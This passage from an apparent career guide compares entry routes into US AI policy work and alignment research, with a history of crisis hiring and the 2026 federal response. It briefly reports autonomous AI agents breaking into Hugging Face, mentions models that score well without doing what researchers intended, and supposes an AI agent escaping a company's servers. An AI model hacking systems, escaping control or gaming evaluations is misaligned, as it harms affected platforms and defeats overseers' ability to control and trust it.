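But superiors can ignore an important question because it seems too technical or because nobody has complained about it yet. If Khan or an unnamed BIS analyst had persuaded the drafters in 2022 to leave out the data-rate test, Nvidia would have found it much harder to design a legal substitute, even if nobody had changed their mind about China.

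People who want influence early in their careers should therefore look for work on technical subjects on which appointees have no fixed view, such as how CAISI tests a model for hidden vulnerabilities. A junior post is much less promising for someone who wants to change the administration's position on state AI laws, because the president has already chosen a side.

This freedom may also be shrinking as AI becomes more prominent. In 2022 few senior officials had strong opinions about frontier models. Now that the president has created a Super Intelligence Force, its members will probably want to settle some questions that analysts used to settle alone. But they will also need more expert advice, so analysts may reach more powerful readers.

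### Success stories and mistakes

Khan and Ball are well known partly because the policies they worked on went ahead. Other people have written equally careful memos that nobody read, or drafted AI bills that never got a hearing. Former staff and their new employers also have reason to emphasise the staff's role. A fairer test would be to follow everyone who took a junior AI policy job in, say, 2021 and count how many could point to a decision they had changed, but no such study seems to exist.

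80,000 Hours warns that staff could also do harm by making AI safety look like one party's cause, reassuring people that the government is managing risks when it isn't, or holding back technology that would have been very beneficial. It adds that a bad government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report.

The guide cites the opioid crisis as an example of well-meant law falling short. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescription drugs, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the larger problem. An aide who bases an AI bill on the amount of computing power used in training could make a similar mistake if developers find another way to make models more capable.

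Inexperienced staff are probably more likely than experienced staff to miss errors. In 2025 a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, who had no background in government or health care, wrote an AI tool to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. An experienced contracting officer would probably have questioned a list on which so many contracts had the same value.

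## Entry into technical alignment research compared with government policy work

People with the right technical training can start paid alignment research about four months after they apply, and often have a paper within a year or so. But the best-known programmes accept only about one applicant in twenty, and nobody is obliged to act on a research paper. A junior official may shape a binding rule, but only after an agency hires her and assigns her important drafting work.

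### From a first course to a research job

Newcomers to technical alignment research usually start by learning to train and test AI models, alone or on a short course, though people with strong backgrounds skip the course. Newcomers then join a programme where an experienced researcher supervises their project. They try to publish the result and use it to get a job at an AI company, nonprofit or university.

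ARENA, a course in London, ran for five weeks in May and June 2026. It covers the basics of neural networks, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and how to design evaluations, and ends with a small project. Participants guessed that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the same material on their own. For people who can't leave a job or family for five weeks, TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time version that takes 14 weeks.

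The next step is MATS, a paid research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its next cohort will run from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Each fellow receives $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. Fellows write a research plan, present a poster at the end, and can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About three-quarters of fellows stay on, according to MATS (2026).

AI companies run their own programmes too. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. More than 80 per cent of the first cohort produced papers, though those fellows had six months. Anthropic doesn't promise fellows a job, but it made full-time offers to over 40 per cent of earlier fellows.

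The MATS admission figures below come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of MATS's unsigned analyses of its selection process.

| Programme | Length | Latest admissions | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 30 offers from 571 applications (5.3 per cent) | 6 of 26 had full-time safety jobs to go to |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, plus an optional extension | 126 offers from 2,203 applications (5.7 per cent) | 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
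| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | No published rate | Over 40 per cent of earlier fellows got a full-time offer |

These outcomes say little about what the programmes themselves achieve. All six of the ARENA participants had secured their jobs before the course began. Six others were in the middle of applications on the last day, two of them thanks to contacts made on the course, so the result may look better in a year. (ARENA also gives its number of offers as 35 in another part of the same report, which would raise the admission rate to about 6 per cent.)

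MATS's 75 per cent figure has a similar problem, because the programme chooses people who already had a good chance of working in the field. A fairer test would compare its fellows with the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, or at least with those who never got a place. The programme's more detailed alumni survey doesn't solve this, and MATS warns that the 123 people who answered were probably more engaged and successful than the rest.

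### The same milestones on each route

The times below run from the day a person applies and assume the first application succeeds. The researcher's start date comes from recent MATS calendars, and the civil servant's from average hiring and clearance times. Most later dates are rough estimates.

| Milestone | Alignment researcher | Civil service analyst | House staffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid work | About 4 months, on a stipend | About 3 months, or up to 11 with a Top Secret clearance | 1 to 6 months (estimate) |
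| First independent output | 6 to 7 months for a poster, 9 to 18 for a paper (estimate) | 1 to 2 years, for part of a draft rule (estimate) | 2 to 4 years, for amendments as a legislative assistant (estimate) |
| First job that isn't a fellowship | 8 to 20 months (estimate) | Same as first paid work | Same as first paid work |
| First wording in a binding text | No usual route | 2 to 3 years (estimate) | 2 to 5 years (estimate) |
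| First decision of their own that others must follow | 3 to 6 years, and only inside a company (estimate) | About 10 years, as a division chief (estimate) | None, because only members vote |

The analyst who needs no clearance may get paid before the researcher does. The researcher advances faster after that, because the fellowship gives her a project of her own from the first weeks, while the analyst spends his first year or two on parts of other people's projects.

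Suppose that in June 2027 a researcher applies for an autumn research fellowship and an analyst applies for a GS-9 post at Commerce. The analyst starts in September and the researcher in October. By summer 2028 the researcher has probably finished a paper, and the analyst has summarised a few hundred public comments. But in 2029 a rule containing the analyst's definition of a controlled chip may take effect, and companies would legally have to follow it.

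A rejected researcher waits about four months to try again, since MATS moved to three cohorts a year with its autumn 2026 cohort. The table also omits training, which matters more. Its timeline starts when a person is ready to apply, which a good computer science student may be at 21. A history graduate who has never programmed would probably need another year or two of study, and could spend that time in a congressional office instead.

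### Why research moves faster

Alignment programmes require few formal credentials. Applicants to Anthropic's January 2027 cohort need to program well in Python, but they don't need a doctorate, previous machine learning experience or published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026). Most research jobs also require no security clearance, so new employees can start as soon as they have signed the contract and left their old jobs. The main exceptions are jobs that involve classified tests or government contracts.

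Mentors can also look directly at what a person produces. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by a fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort, describes a coding test, a test of research reasoning built around an invented scenario, essays on possible experiments and a 25-minute interview. The applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the application, including about 20 to 25 on the essays. During the fellowship, a mentor sees months of a fellow's research before an employer has to decide whether to hire them. Policy analysts have less to show, because most of their memos are confidential and it can take years to find out whether a rule worked.

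The application is a much poorer guide to research ability than the fellowship. An analysis by MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted who got in across three cohorts, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The whole application explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The test's correlation with ratings was low partly because mentors rated only the people they had admitted, who were probably all quite good at coding. Still, a rejection is weak evidence that someone would be a bad researcher.

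Funding also arrives faster than in government, because companies pay for their own fellowships and philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, which supports ARENA, don't have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. Fellowships can pay well too. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, which is roughly the top of the General Schedule. A 23-year-old with no publications could therefore earn at the same rate as a federal division chief with decades of experience for four months.

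### Who gets in

The number of applicants to MATS rose from 878 to about 2,200 over three cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. At an admission rate of 5.7 per cent, someone with an average chance who applied to all three cohorts in a year would have about a 16 per cent chance of getting in, if the attempts were independent. They aren't really independent, because a weak candidate will probably stay weak, but people who reapply do better than first-time applicants. Leaving a good job on these odds would be reckless.

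In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 6.4 per cent of applicants who selected the empirical research track and 3.8 per cent of those who selected policy and strategy. Applicants could select more than one track, so these aren't exact rates for separate groups. Still, MATS's policy places are probably not a safe alternative to government for a political science graduate.

"No experience required" usually means no experience in AI safety. Of the 26 people who completed the latest ARENA course, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, and 8 had already worked or done research in AI safety. The autumn MATS fellow's résumé included no machine learning, but it listed a degree in mathematics and computer science, a software internship and three research papers in other fields. Even so, eight of the nine research groups rejected the fellow, as did two other fellowships.

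Senior researchers' time is probably the tightest limit. MATS has about 100 mentors for a cohort of 120 fellows, and most of the mentors also have research jobs. In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached mentor review, but mentors ranked only 189 of them. More donations could fund more stipends within months, but training another good mentor takes years.

Immigration status is less of a barrier to alignment research than to federal work, though it still excludes some people. People of any nationality can apply to MATS, and it helps its international fellows, who make up about half the total, get J-1 exchange visas. Some J-1 holders must then live in their home country for two years before they can get an American green card, which would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to join the US government later. Anthropic asks that applicants already have the right to work full time in the United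 States, Britain or Canada.

### What a paper can't do

A first paper is not equivalent to a first rule, because companies can ignore research findings. If a fellow finds a reliable way to detect hidden vulnerabilities in a model, one company might adopt it within weeks, another might say it will look into it, and a third might ignore it because the test would delay a product. The fellow can't force any of them to use it. An export rule is binding on every company it covers, and breaking it can lead to fines or prison.

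But research has its own advantages. A useful method can spread to several companies and countries without a comment period or a change of government, and a later administration can't repeal it. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports more than 220 papers by its fellows, and its citation figures imply that 59 of them have at least 59 citations each. This shows that other researchers read the work, but not how much safer any model became. The evidence on junior policy staff has a very similar gap.

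A researcher gains some authority inside a company if managers agree not to release a model until her team has tested it, but they can usually change that commitment. The table's estimate of three to six years also assumes that she joins a company that gives its safety teams this role.

The comparison therefore depends on what is missing. Another researcher is probably more useful than another analyst when regulators want to require a certain safety test but nobody has invented a good one, and less useful when the test exists but companies don't use it.

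### Moving from research into CAISI

Researchers can change routes later. In April 2024, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (which later became CAISI), less than six months after the government announced it. He had previously led alignment work at OpenAI and founded a nonprofit research group. He had finished his doctorate only about seven years before the appointment and had never worked his way up the federal grades.

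CAISI has also recruited less famous people directly. A recent job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, used direct-hire authority, so everyone who met the minimum requirements went straight to the selecting manager. The lower of the two pay bands required basic competencies and one year of technical work at the GS-12 level. Education could not substitute for this experience, so applicants with a new doctorate could count only the research they did while earning it.

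A MATS fellowship can be long enough to meet this requirement. The 12-week program plus a 6-month extension gives about 38 weeks of experience, which is short of a year, but a 12-month extension brings the total to about 64. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and takes the longer extension could have the necessary year by January 2028, if the agency accepts that her work was difficult enough. She might then join CAISI at roughly GS-13 level in mid-2028. An analyst who joins Commerce at GS-9 in April 2027 would need fast promotions to reach GS-13 by 2030.

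So an American citizen with technical ability may reach a mid-level government post faster by doing two years of research than by starting in government. This depends on a vacancy, though, and the post isn't permanent. The agency can extend the appointment up to four years without another competition, and may require a one-year trial period. New staff must also disclose their finances. Someone who owns shares in an AI company would probably have to sell them or stay out of work that affects the company, which could be most of the work at CAISI.

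CAISI has few jobs to offer. Its budget stayed at $10 million from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and no computing. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House committee that CAISI needs to attract talented people for "tours of duty" but competes with private employers who pay far more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bipartisan bill would raise the budget to $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new members arrive in January, supporters will have to start again.

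#### When the old employer is the problem

The risk of moving directly from a company to the top of the center became obvious in April 2026, when Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and he was out within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether he had properly started. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still in onboarding, and quoted no official who gave Anthropic as the reason.

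His replacement, Chris Fall, had the kind of career the federal government normally rewards, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior posts in naval research and at the White House, and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he resigned in July, three months after his appointment. Burns's research experience got him the post quickly but couldn't protect him from a political objection, and Fall's long government career didn't keep him there either. Technical staff attract less attention than directors, but an applicant from a company that is fighting with the administration should expect questions.

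Joseph Bloom was a MATS fellow in early 2024 and now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. He had already built research software that other people used, and MATS features him on its website because he did well. Still, he reached a government leadership post in less than three years, which the American grade system seldom allows.

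### When AI agents do the research

AI agents have started to do alignment research, including in a study Anthropic published in August 2026. If they improve quickly, they could change what a new researcher is useful for and how much it matters to start soon.

AI agents are likely to take over well-defined experiments first, because a program can score the results and the agents can keep retrying. Supervisors often give these same tasks to beginners. A mentor who could quickly get the experiments from agents might decide not to spend time on a fellow. Programmes that select for coding ability will have to reconsider their criteria, and some already give more weight to other skills. For its summer 2026 empirical places, MATS gave research skills half of an applicant's score and technical skills 35 per cent. ARENA's participants have asked for more teaching on how to work with coding agents.

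However, somebody still has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when an answer is wrong. Suppose a mentor can properly check ten experiments a week. If two fellows run three each, she can check them all. If agents run thirty, most of the results go unchecked, and a fellow who can reliably check another ten is more useful than one who used to run three. Checking matters particularly because alignment researchers worry about models that score well without doing what the researchers wanted, and they can't simply ask a similar model whether that has happened.

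The prospect of agents running most experiments strengthens the case for entering quickly, at least for people who are nearly ready, and weakens the case for spending a year learning to write training code from scratch. Someone who expects this to happen by 2029 would expect about two useful years from a fellowship that starts in 2027 and very little from a doctorate that ends in 2032. But people usually develop research judgement by running many experiments and making mistakes. If agents take over that work, newcomers may need longer before anyone trusts them to check the results, which could slow the technical route.

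Junior policy staff face a similar problem, because agents can also summarise public comments and draft regulatory text. But Congress gives officials the power to issue rules, and better drafting tools don't change who has to sign them. Those officials will increasingly receive safety reports that companies write with help from their own models. They'll need people on hand who have done enough research to see what is wrong with those reports.

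## Crises and wartime mobilization as shortcuts to senior posts

Reaching a senior federal post usually takes more than a decade, but in an emergency some people get there within weeks. Neel Kashkari was 35 in October 2008 when he took charge of a $700 billion rescue of American banks, three days after it became law. Since 1940, the people who rose furthest in American emergencies were mostly eminent already or worked close to those in charge. The appointments that followed the AI incidents of summer 2026 fit this pattern so far. Stories like Kashkari's still encourage people to wait for a policy window, a short period when an issue has enough attention and support to make action possible.

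### How emergencies shorten the ladder

In an ordinary office, people at every grade are already waiting for promotion. A new emergency body has no incumbents, so all its jobs are open at once, including the senior ones. It has to fill them quickly, so its head has no time to advertise and usually calls people she has worked with, and equally able people she doesn't know never hear about the jobs. A well-connected 35-year-old can reach a senior post ten years earlier this way.

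Agencies can also use special powers to avoid the normal hiring process. Direct-hire authority, which drops the rating and ranking of applicants, is one. These are the other main ones:

| Power | What it allows | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-need appointment | Hiring someone without a competition | 30 days, plus one 30-day extension |
| Special excepted authority | Hiring for a particular emergency on terms that OPM sets | Depends on the emergency |
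| Detail | Lending an employee to another office | 120 days at a time, renewable |
| Special government employee | Bringing in an outside expert under lighter ethics rules | 130 days of work in a year |
| Acting appointment | Filling a vacant Senate-confirmed post temporarily | 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending |

Details and acting appointments are open only to people who already work for the government. A GS-9 analyst on detail to a White House task force normally keeps her grade and salary, but she may brief officials she would otherwise not meet for years. Outsiders can come in through the other three, mostly on short terms that give them no right to a permanent job. Classified work still requires a clearance under all of these powers.

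Crises also favour insiders because they move faster than ordinary hiring. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the bank rescue became law on 3 October. Hiring now takes an average of 91 days from job notice to first day. At that pace, someone who answered an ordinary notice on the day Lehman failed would have started on 15 December, after the Treasury had committed most of the rescue's first $350 billion.

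### Who got in between 1940 and 2020

The people below are well-known examples, not a random sample. Ages are at the time of appointment.

| Who | Emergency job | Earlier work | How fast | Authority | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush, 50 | Head of the National Defense Research Committee, 1940 | Engineer and head of a research institution | 15 days after he proposed it | Order under a 1916 defence law | Ran its successor until 1947 |
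| William Knudsen, 61 | Adviser on industrial production, 1940 | President of General Motors | 18 days after Germany invaded western Europe | The same 1916 law | Lost his civilian post in 1942 and became an army general |
| John Kenneth Galbraith, 32 | Head of price controls, 1941 | Economist at Princeton | When the price office opened | Executive order | Left under pressure in 1943, later an ambassador |
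| Richard Nixon, 29 | Junior lawyer on tyre rationing, 1942 | Lawyer in a small California town | A month after Pearl Harbor | Staff appointment in the price office | Joined the navy within the year |
| Neel Kashkari, 35 | Head of the bank rescue, 2008 | Banker, then Treasury official | 3 days after the law | The rescue law | Left in 2009, later head of a regional Federal Reserve bank |
| Brian Deese, 31 | White House aide on the car industry rescue, 2009 | Think tanks and political campaigns | At the start of the new administration | White House staff appointment | Headed the National Economic Council from 2021 |
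| Moncef Slaoui, 60 | Chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Head of vaccines at the drug company GSK | 2 months after the national emergency began | A contract worth $1 | Resigned in January 2021 |
| Volunteers, many in their twenties | White House search for medical supplies, 2020 | Consulting and investment firms | Days or weeks | Unpaid service | Mostly went back to their firms |

#### The Second World War

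Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had by June 1940 worked in Washington for 17 months and chaired the government's committee on aviation research. He took President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page plan for a new committee on military science, and Roosevelt approved it in about 15 minutes. Bush filled the new committee with men he knew, including the presidents of Harvard and MIT.

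The committee mostly gave contracts to universities and companies, so its scientists didn't have to join the civil service. Contract research also gave young people responsibility early. Richard Feynman led a group of theorists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in his mid-twenties, soon after his doctorate. But he had no say over how the government used the bomb, so his promotion is better evidence that crises speed up research careers than that they speed up policy careers.

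Some barriers remained. Bush's committee excluded foreign-born scientists from the panel that supervised uranium research, although refugees such as Leo Szilard had done much to interest the government in the subject.

Companies supplied the government with hundreds of executives, known as "dollar-a-year men". The law generally barred agencies from accepting free work, so the executives took a nominal salary while most stayed on their companies' payrolls. They knew how to run factories, which few civil servants did, but they also helped place orders that could benefit their employers. A Senate committee under Harry Truman attacked the arrangement in January 1942. That month Roosevelt replaced the agency that Knudsen had been running and chose Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, Roebuck, to lead the new one.

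Ordinary staff came in through war-service appointments. From March 1942 the Civil Service Commission simplified its tests and made most new appointments temporary, lasting until six months after the war. Federal civilian employment rose from about one million in 1940 to 3.8 million in 1945, and new clerks could become supervisors within months. This was probably the largest promotion of junior people in the government's history. But most of the jobs were in places like shipyards, arsenals and supply offices and had little to do with policy, and most of the people in them had no right to stay when the war ended. Congress later passed the Whitten Amendment in response to the rapid wartime promotions.

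Galbraith is the best wartime example of someone reaching a senior post young. At 32 he led the division that set prices for much of the American economy, but he had already finished his doctorate seven years earlier, taught at Harvard and Princeton, and advised the government's defence commission in 1940. He also had little protection when businesses and members of Congress turned against him.

Nixon joined the same office nine months later, with help from a former law professor who already worked there. He had no background in price control and did routine legal work on the rules for rationing tyres. His later rise came through elections. The war got both men into government quickly, but only the one with years of relevant work ran a division.

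#### The bank rescue of 2008

Kashkari was a banker at Goldman Sachs who followed the firm's chief executive, Henry Paulson, to the Treasury in 2006. In April 2008 he and a Treasury economist, Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo nicknamed "Break the Glass" on what to do if the financial crisis became much worse. It mainly proposed that the government buy up to $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks. When Lehman failed five months later, Paulson had a trusted aide who had already thought about the problem.

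The plan changed almost immediately, when the Treasury decided to put capital directly into banks, which the memo had listed only as an alternative. But writing the memo had given Kashkari months of practice with the choices and had shown Paulson how capable he was.

The rescue law gave the Treasury direct-hire authority and let the secretary name an interim head for the programme without waiting for Senate confirmation. Even so, much of the early staff came on loan from elsewhere in the government. People who already had a federal job and a willing supervisor could join the programme within days.

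Deese came closest to being an unknown junior with real influence. He had not yet finished law school when he joined the White House, and for a few weeks he was almost the only official working full time on the car industry's collapse. He helped to persuade the president's advisers that letting Chrysler close would cost too much. But he had spent the previous year on presidential campaigns, where he got to know the people who became President Obama's economic team. The campaign got him into the White House before the emergency gave him a much bigger job than his age would suggest.

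#### COVID-19

Two officials already in government came up with the idea for Operation Warp Speed, the programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, in April 2020. Peter Marks ran the vaccine centre at the Food and Drug Administration, and Robert Kadlec was the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness. As a Senate aide, Kadlec had helped write the 2006 law creating the agency that later paid for much of the vaccine development.

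The administration then put better-known people in charge, with Slaoui as chief adviser and an army general, Gustave Perna, as chief operating officer. As a contractor, Slaoui was exempt from the financial disclosure and divestment rules for federal employees, and he kept his GSK shares. Critics objected to this conflict of interest, much as Truman had in 1942. The US first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, seven months after the programme's launch.

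For jobs below the senior level, OPM gave agencies a special excepted-service authority in March 2020 to hire temporary staff for the pandemic, initially for up to a year. This brought people in quickly, but a one-year post is at best the start of a career.

Recruiting outsiders in a crisis can go wrong. In March 2020 President Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, brought in volunteers to help find masks, ventilators and other equipment, though many had little or no experience buying medical supplies. Max Kennedy Jr., a 26-year-old volunteer, complained to Congress that they used their own laptops and personal email accounts and had to prioritize tips from the president's political allies. The team also forwarded a Silicon Valley engineer's offer to supply ventilators. New York State paid him $69 million for ventilators that he never delivered.

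Deese worked for experienced officials who knew how to test his arguments, while the volunteers were trying to do a specialised purchasing job themselves. They were not necessarily less able than he was. A crisis leader who brings in clever juniors probably needs to have them work with people who have done the job before.

### Correcting for the cases people remember

Kashkari and Galbraith are famous because emergencies made their preparation useful. Others prepared just as carefully but were less lucky. In 2016, National Security Council staff wrote a detailed playbook for the early response to a dangerous epidemic. The next administration broke up the office responsible for it in 2018 and didn't follow the playbook in 2020. Beth Cameron, who had led the office, was outside government by then and didn't return until 2021.

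An official with expertise and the right post when a crisis began could still lose that post. In January 2020 Rick Bright headed the agency that Kadlec's law had created, and he warned early about a shortage of masks. Officials removed him in April. He said they did so because he had resisted the wide use of unproven malaria drugs, but the department disputed his account.

A fair test would list everyone who worked on pandemics or bank failures before each crisis, inside and outside government, and count how many gained a senior post. Nobody seems to have made such a list. The evidence that exists suggests a rough order:

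- **Eminent outsiders** got the most senior jobs, as Bush, Knudsen and Slaoui did. There were very few such jobs, and each man had spent decades earning his reputation.
- **Insiders with relevant plans** had the best chance among people who weren't famous. They still needed a superior who trusted them, as Kashkari did and Bright did not.
- **Unknown juniors** got in by the hundred thousand during the war, but seldom near the main decisions. Those who did get close usually came through a campaign, a former boss or a personal connection.

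The opposite bias is also possible. The influence of junior staff often becomes public only long afterwards, if at all, so some of the people who shaped these policies are probably missing from every account.

### The federal response of 2026

In July 2026 autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In late September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 4 October, about twelve weeks after the attack, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

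Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports the force's membership. The table's cyber appointments come from Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director* and MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, protects civilian federal networks.

| Who | New role | Where they came from | Position in late November 2026 |
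|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Head of the force, and acting national cyber director | Director of national intelligence | Holds all three posts |
| Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor | Vice chairs of the force | Heads of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and OPM | Keep their old posts too |
| Condoleezza Rice, David Sacks | External participants in the force | A former secretary of state and Trump's first AI czar | Part-time roles |
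| Kirsten Davies | Nominee for national cyber director | The Pentagon's chief information officer | Advises Clayton until the Senate votes |
| Michael LoSapio | Nominee to head CISA | Head of information security at the software company Palantir | Waiting for the Senate |

Seven of these eight people had already held senior federal roles. The exception, LoSapio, had worked at Palantir for most of the time since 2013. The crisis didn't create the opening for him at CISA, which has had no confirmed director since January 2025. A permanent director needs Senate confirmation, which emergency hiring powers can't bypass, and the previous nomination failed after a senator reportedly blocked it over a shipyard contract.

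The force's leaders once worked outside government. Kupor was a managing partner at a venture capital firm and Michael was an executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. But they had entered government through ordinary political appointments before the attack, so they were available when Trump wanted a team quickly.

Clayton has no background in AI, but he worked through an earlier crisis, representing Goldman Sachs in 2008, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Technical credentials seem to have counted for more in the cyber post. Sean Cairncross, the previous national cyber director, had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee. He lost the job in November after a series of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the right credentials, according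 to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Davies has run cybersecurity for large companies, and that expertise helped secure the nomination. But Isenstadt and Curi's *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (2026) first reported that the acting job went to Clayton. He could start immediately because the Senate had already confirmed him for another post.

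#### Little sign of a new staff

No statute gives the force authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It probably depends on its members' agencies for staff and money, then. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study cyber threats, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its first large piece of work therefore went to an existing panel, which Sacks co-chairs, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Junior staff may do much of the force's drafting, but a public list of them is hard to find.

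CAISI, the office with the most directly relevant skills, has gained little. Its budget has not grown, and Arvind Raman, the former engineering dean who has been its acting director since July, also has to run NIST, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The three senior officials due to move to the White House may benefit. They would be this year's clearest case of specialist insiders rising because of the crisis, but the Reuters report did not name them.

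#### Whether juniors gained

CISA provides the best evidence of wider hiring. By 25 November it had added more than 200 people in critical jobs and expected to hire over 400 more, after the White House waived limits on its hiring (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). At a hearing six days earlier, members of Congress heard that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. If that figure accounts for the 200 new staff, hiring 400 more would leave CISA about 600 employees below its January 2025 level.

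The attack may not explain all of this hiring, because DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*, reported in June that CISA was already preparing to expand. DiMolfetta also describes how one senior official's departure for the White House set off a series of internal moves. When the head of an office leaves for a crisis post, a deputy can move up, and someone may then get the deputy's job. Insiders can easily see these vacancies, which may never appear in a public notice.

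Most of the US Tech Force's engineers, few of whom work on AI policy, also started after June. But the programme began seven months before the attack, and many of the engineers had applied in the winter or spring. The crisis can't have prompted those applications, though it may have given agencies another reason to hire the applicants.

In September Kupor toured university campuses and conservative media programmes to find young recruits and said he wanted more people like Edward Coristine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers*. But Coristine had political backing that a campus tour can't give to thousands of students.

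Junior people seem to have gained jobs since July but no visible authority over AI policy. It is still early, though, and the public didn't know about much of Deese's role in the car rescue for months. The force's charter reportedly raises the question of whether AI companies must report security breaches. If a 28-year-old is now drafting the recommendation on that, her name may not become public until 2027 or later.

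### Being inside first, or moving in when the window opens

John Kingdon, who popularised the idea of policy windows, argued that advocates need to have their proposals ready before a window opens, because it may soon close. This is a reason to prepare, but not necessarily in a government job, since people can also prepare at a think tank or a company.

The case for already being in government when a crisis hits is mostly about time and trust. In mid-July 2026, an analyst at CISA could have asked for a detail to the White House cyber office the day after the Hugging Face attack became public. An outsider who applied that day for an ordinary job that needed no clearance would have started in mid-October at the average hiring speed, around the time of the force's first meeting. If the job required a Top Secret clearance, she might not start until spring 2027.

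Agencies also lose willing candidates when hiring is slow. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, said in November that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in government work through her organisation. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reported that she asked whether agencies could hire an interested candidate within two months and warned that many take other jobs while they wait. Competition can also increase sharply. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first cohort, and applications later reached 3,000. Someone who plans to join the government when AI becomes urgent should expect many others to have the same plan.

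The best argument for staying outside government is that nobody knows which office will matter in a crisis, or whether a job there will last until then. An engineer who joined CISA in 2024 to be ready for an AI-enabled cyberattack could have been among the nearly 1,000 people who left before the agency started hiring again. A researcher outside government could have spent the same two years testing models and publishing the results. Government work can also associate a person with one administration, and the next may not want them.

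The cases support staying flexible mainly for people who are already eminent. An established expert on dangerous AI capabilities who has friends among senior officials can probably stay at a university or company and expect a call from government in a crisis. Slaoui and the wartime executives did this. The strategy is much weaker for a 25-year-old, because an official who needs help within days has no reason to think of her.

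A person can get a senior post in a crisis without having spent a decade in government. Galbraith advised the defence commission less than a year before he took over price control. Kashkari had been at the Treasury for just over two years, and Bush in Washington for less than a year and a half. Deese's connection with Obama's team was also recent. All of them already had useful skills, but the contact with government that made them easy to choose was fairly short. These are all success stories, so two years in government doesn't guarantee a senior post. But they suggest that an early-career person gains more from a year or two in an office likely to handle an AI emergency than from waiting until she is senior enough to run it.

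Where she first works could therefore matter more than her grade. A GS-9 post on a CISA team that responds to incidents, or a fellowship with a committee that oversees AI, would put her near the people who will need help. There she can write a short plan for a problem her superiors haven't had time to study, such as what the government should do in the first 48 hours after an AI agent escapes from a company's servers. If she then leaves for a research job, her former colleagues will still know to call her.

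## Whether a government policy career pays off before transformative AI

An analyst who joins the Commerce Department at GS-9 in April 2027 might, at an ordinary pace, run a division in 2037. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the world well before then. If they are right, she will spend the most important years in junior posts. Her career would still have value, because junior officials sometimes shape rules and governments will probably still have decisions to make afterwards. But the timing affects which jobs are worth taking and how many years to spend preparing for them.

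### What forecasters expect

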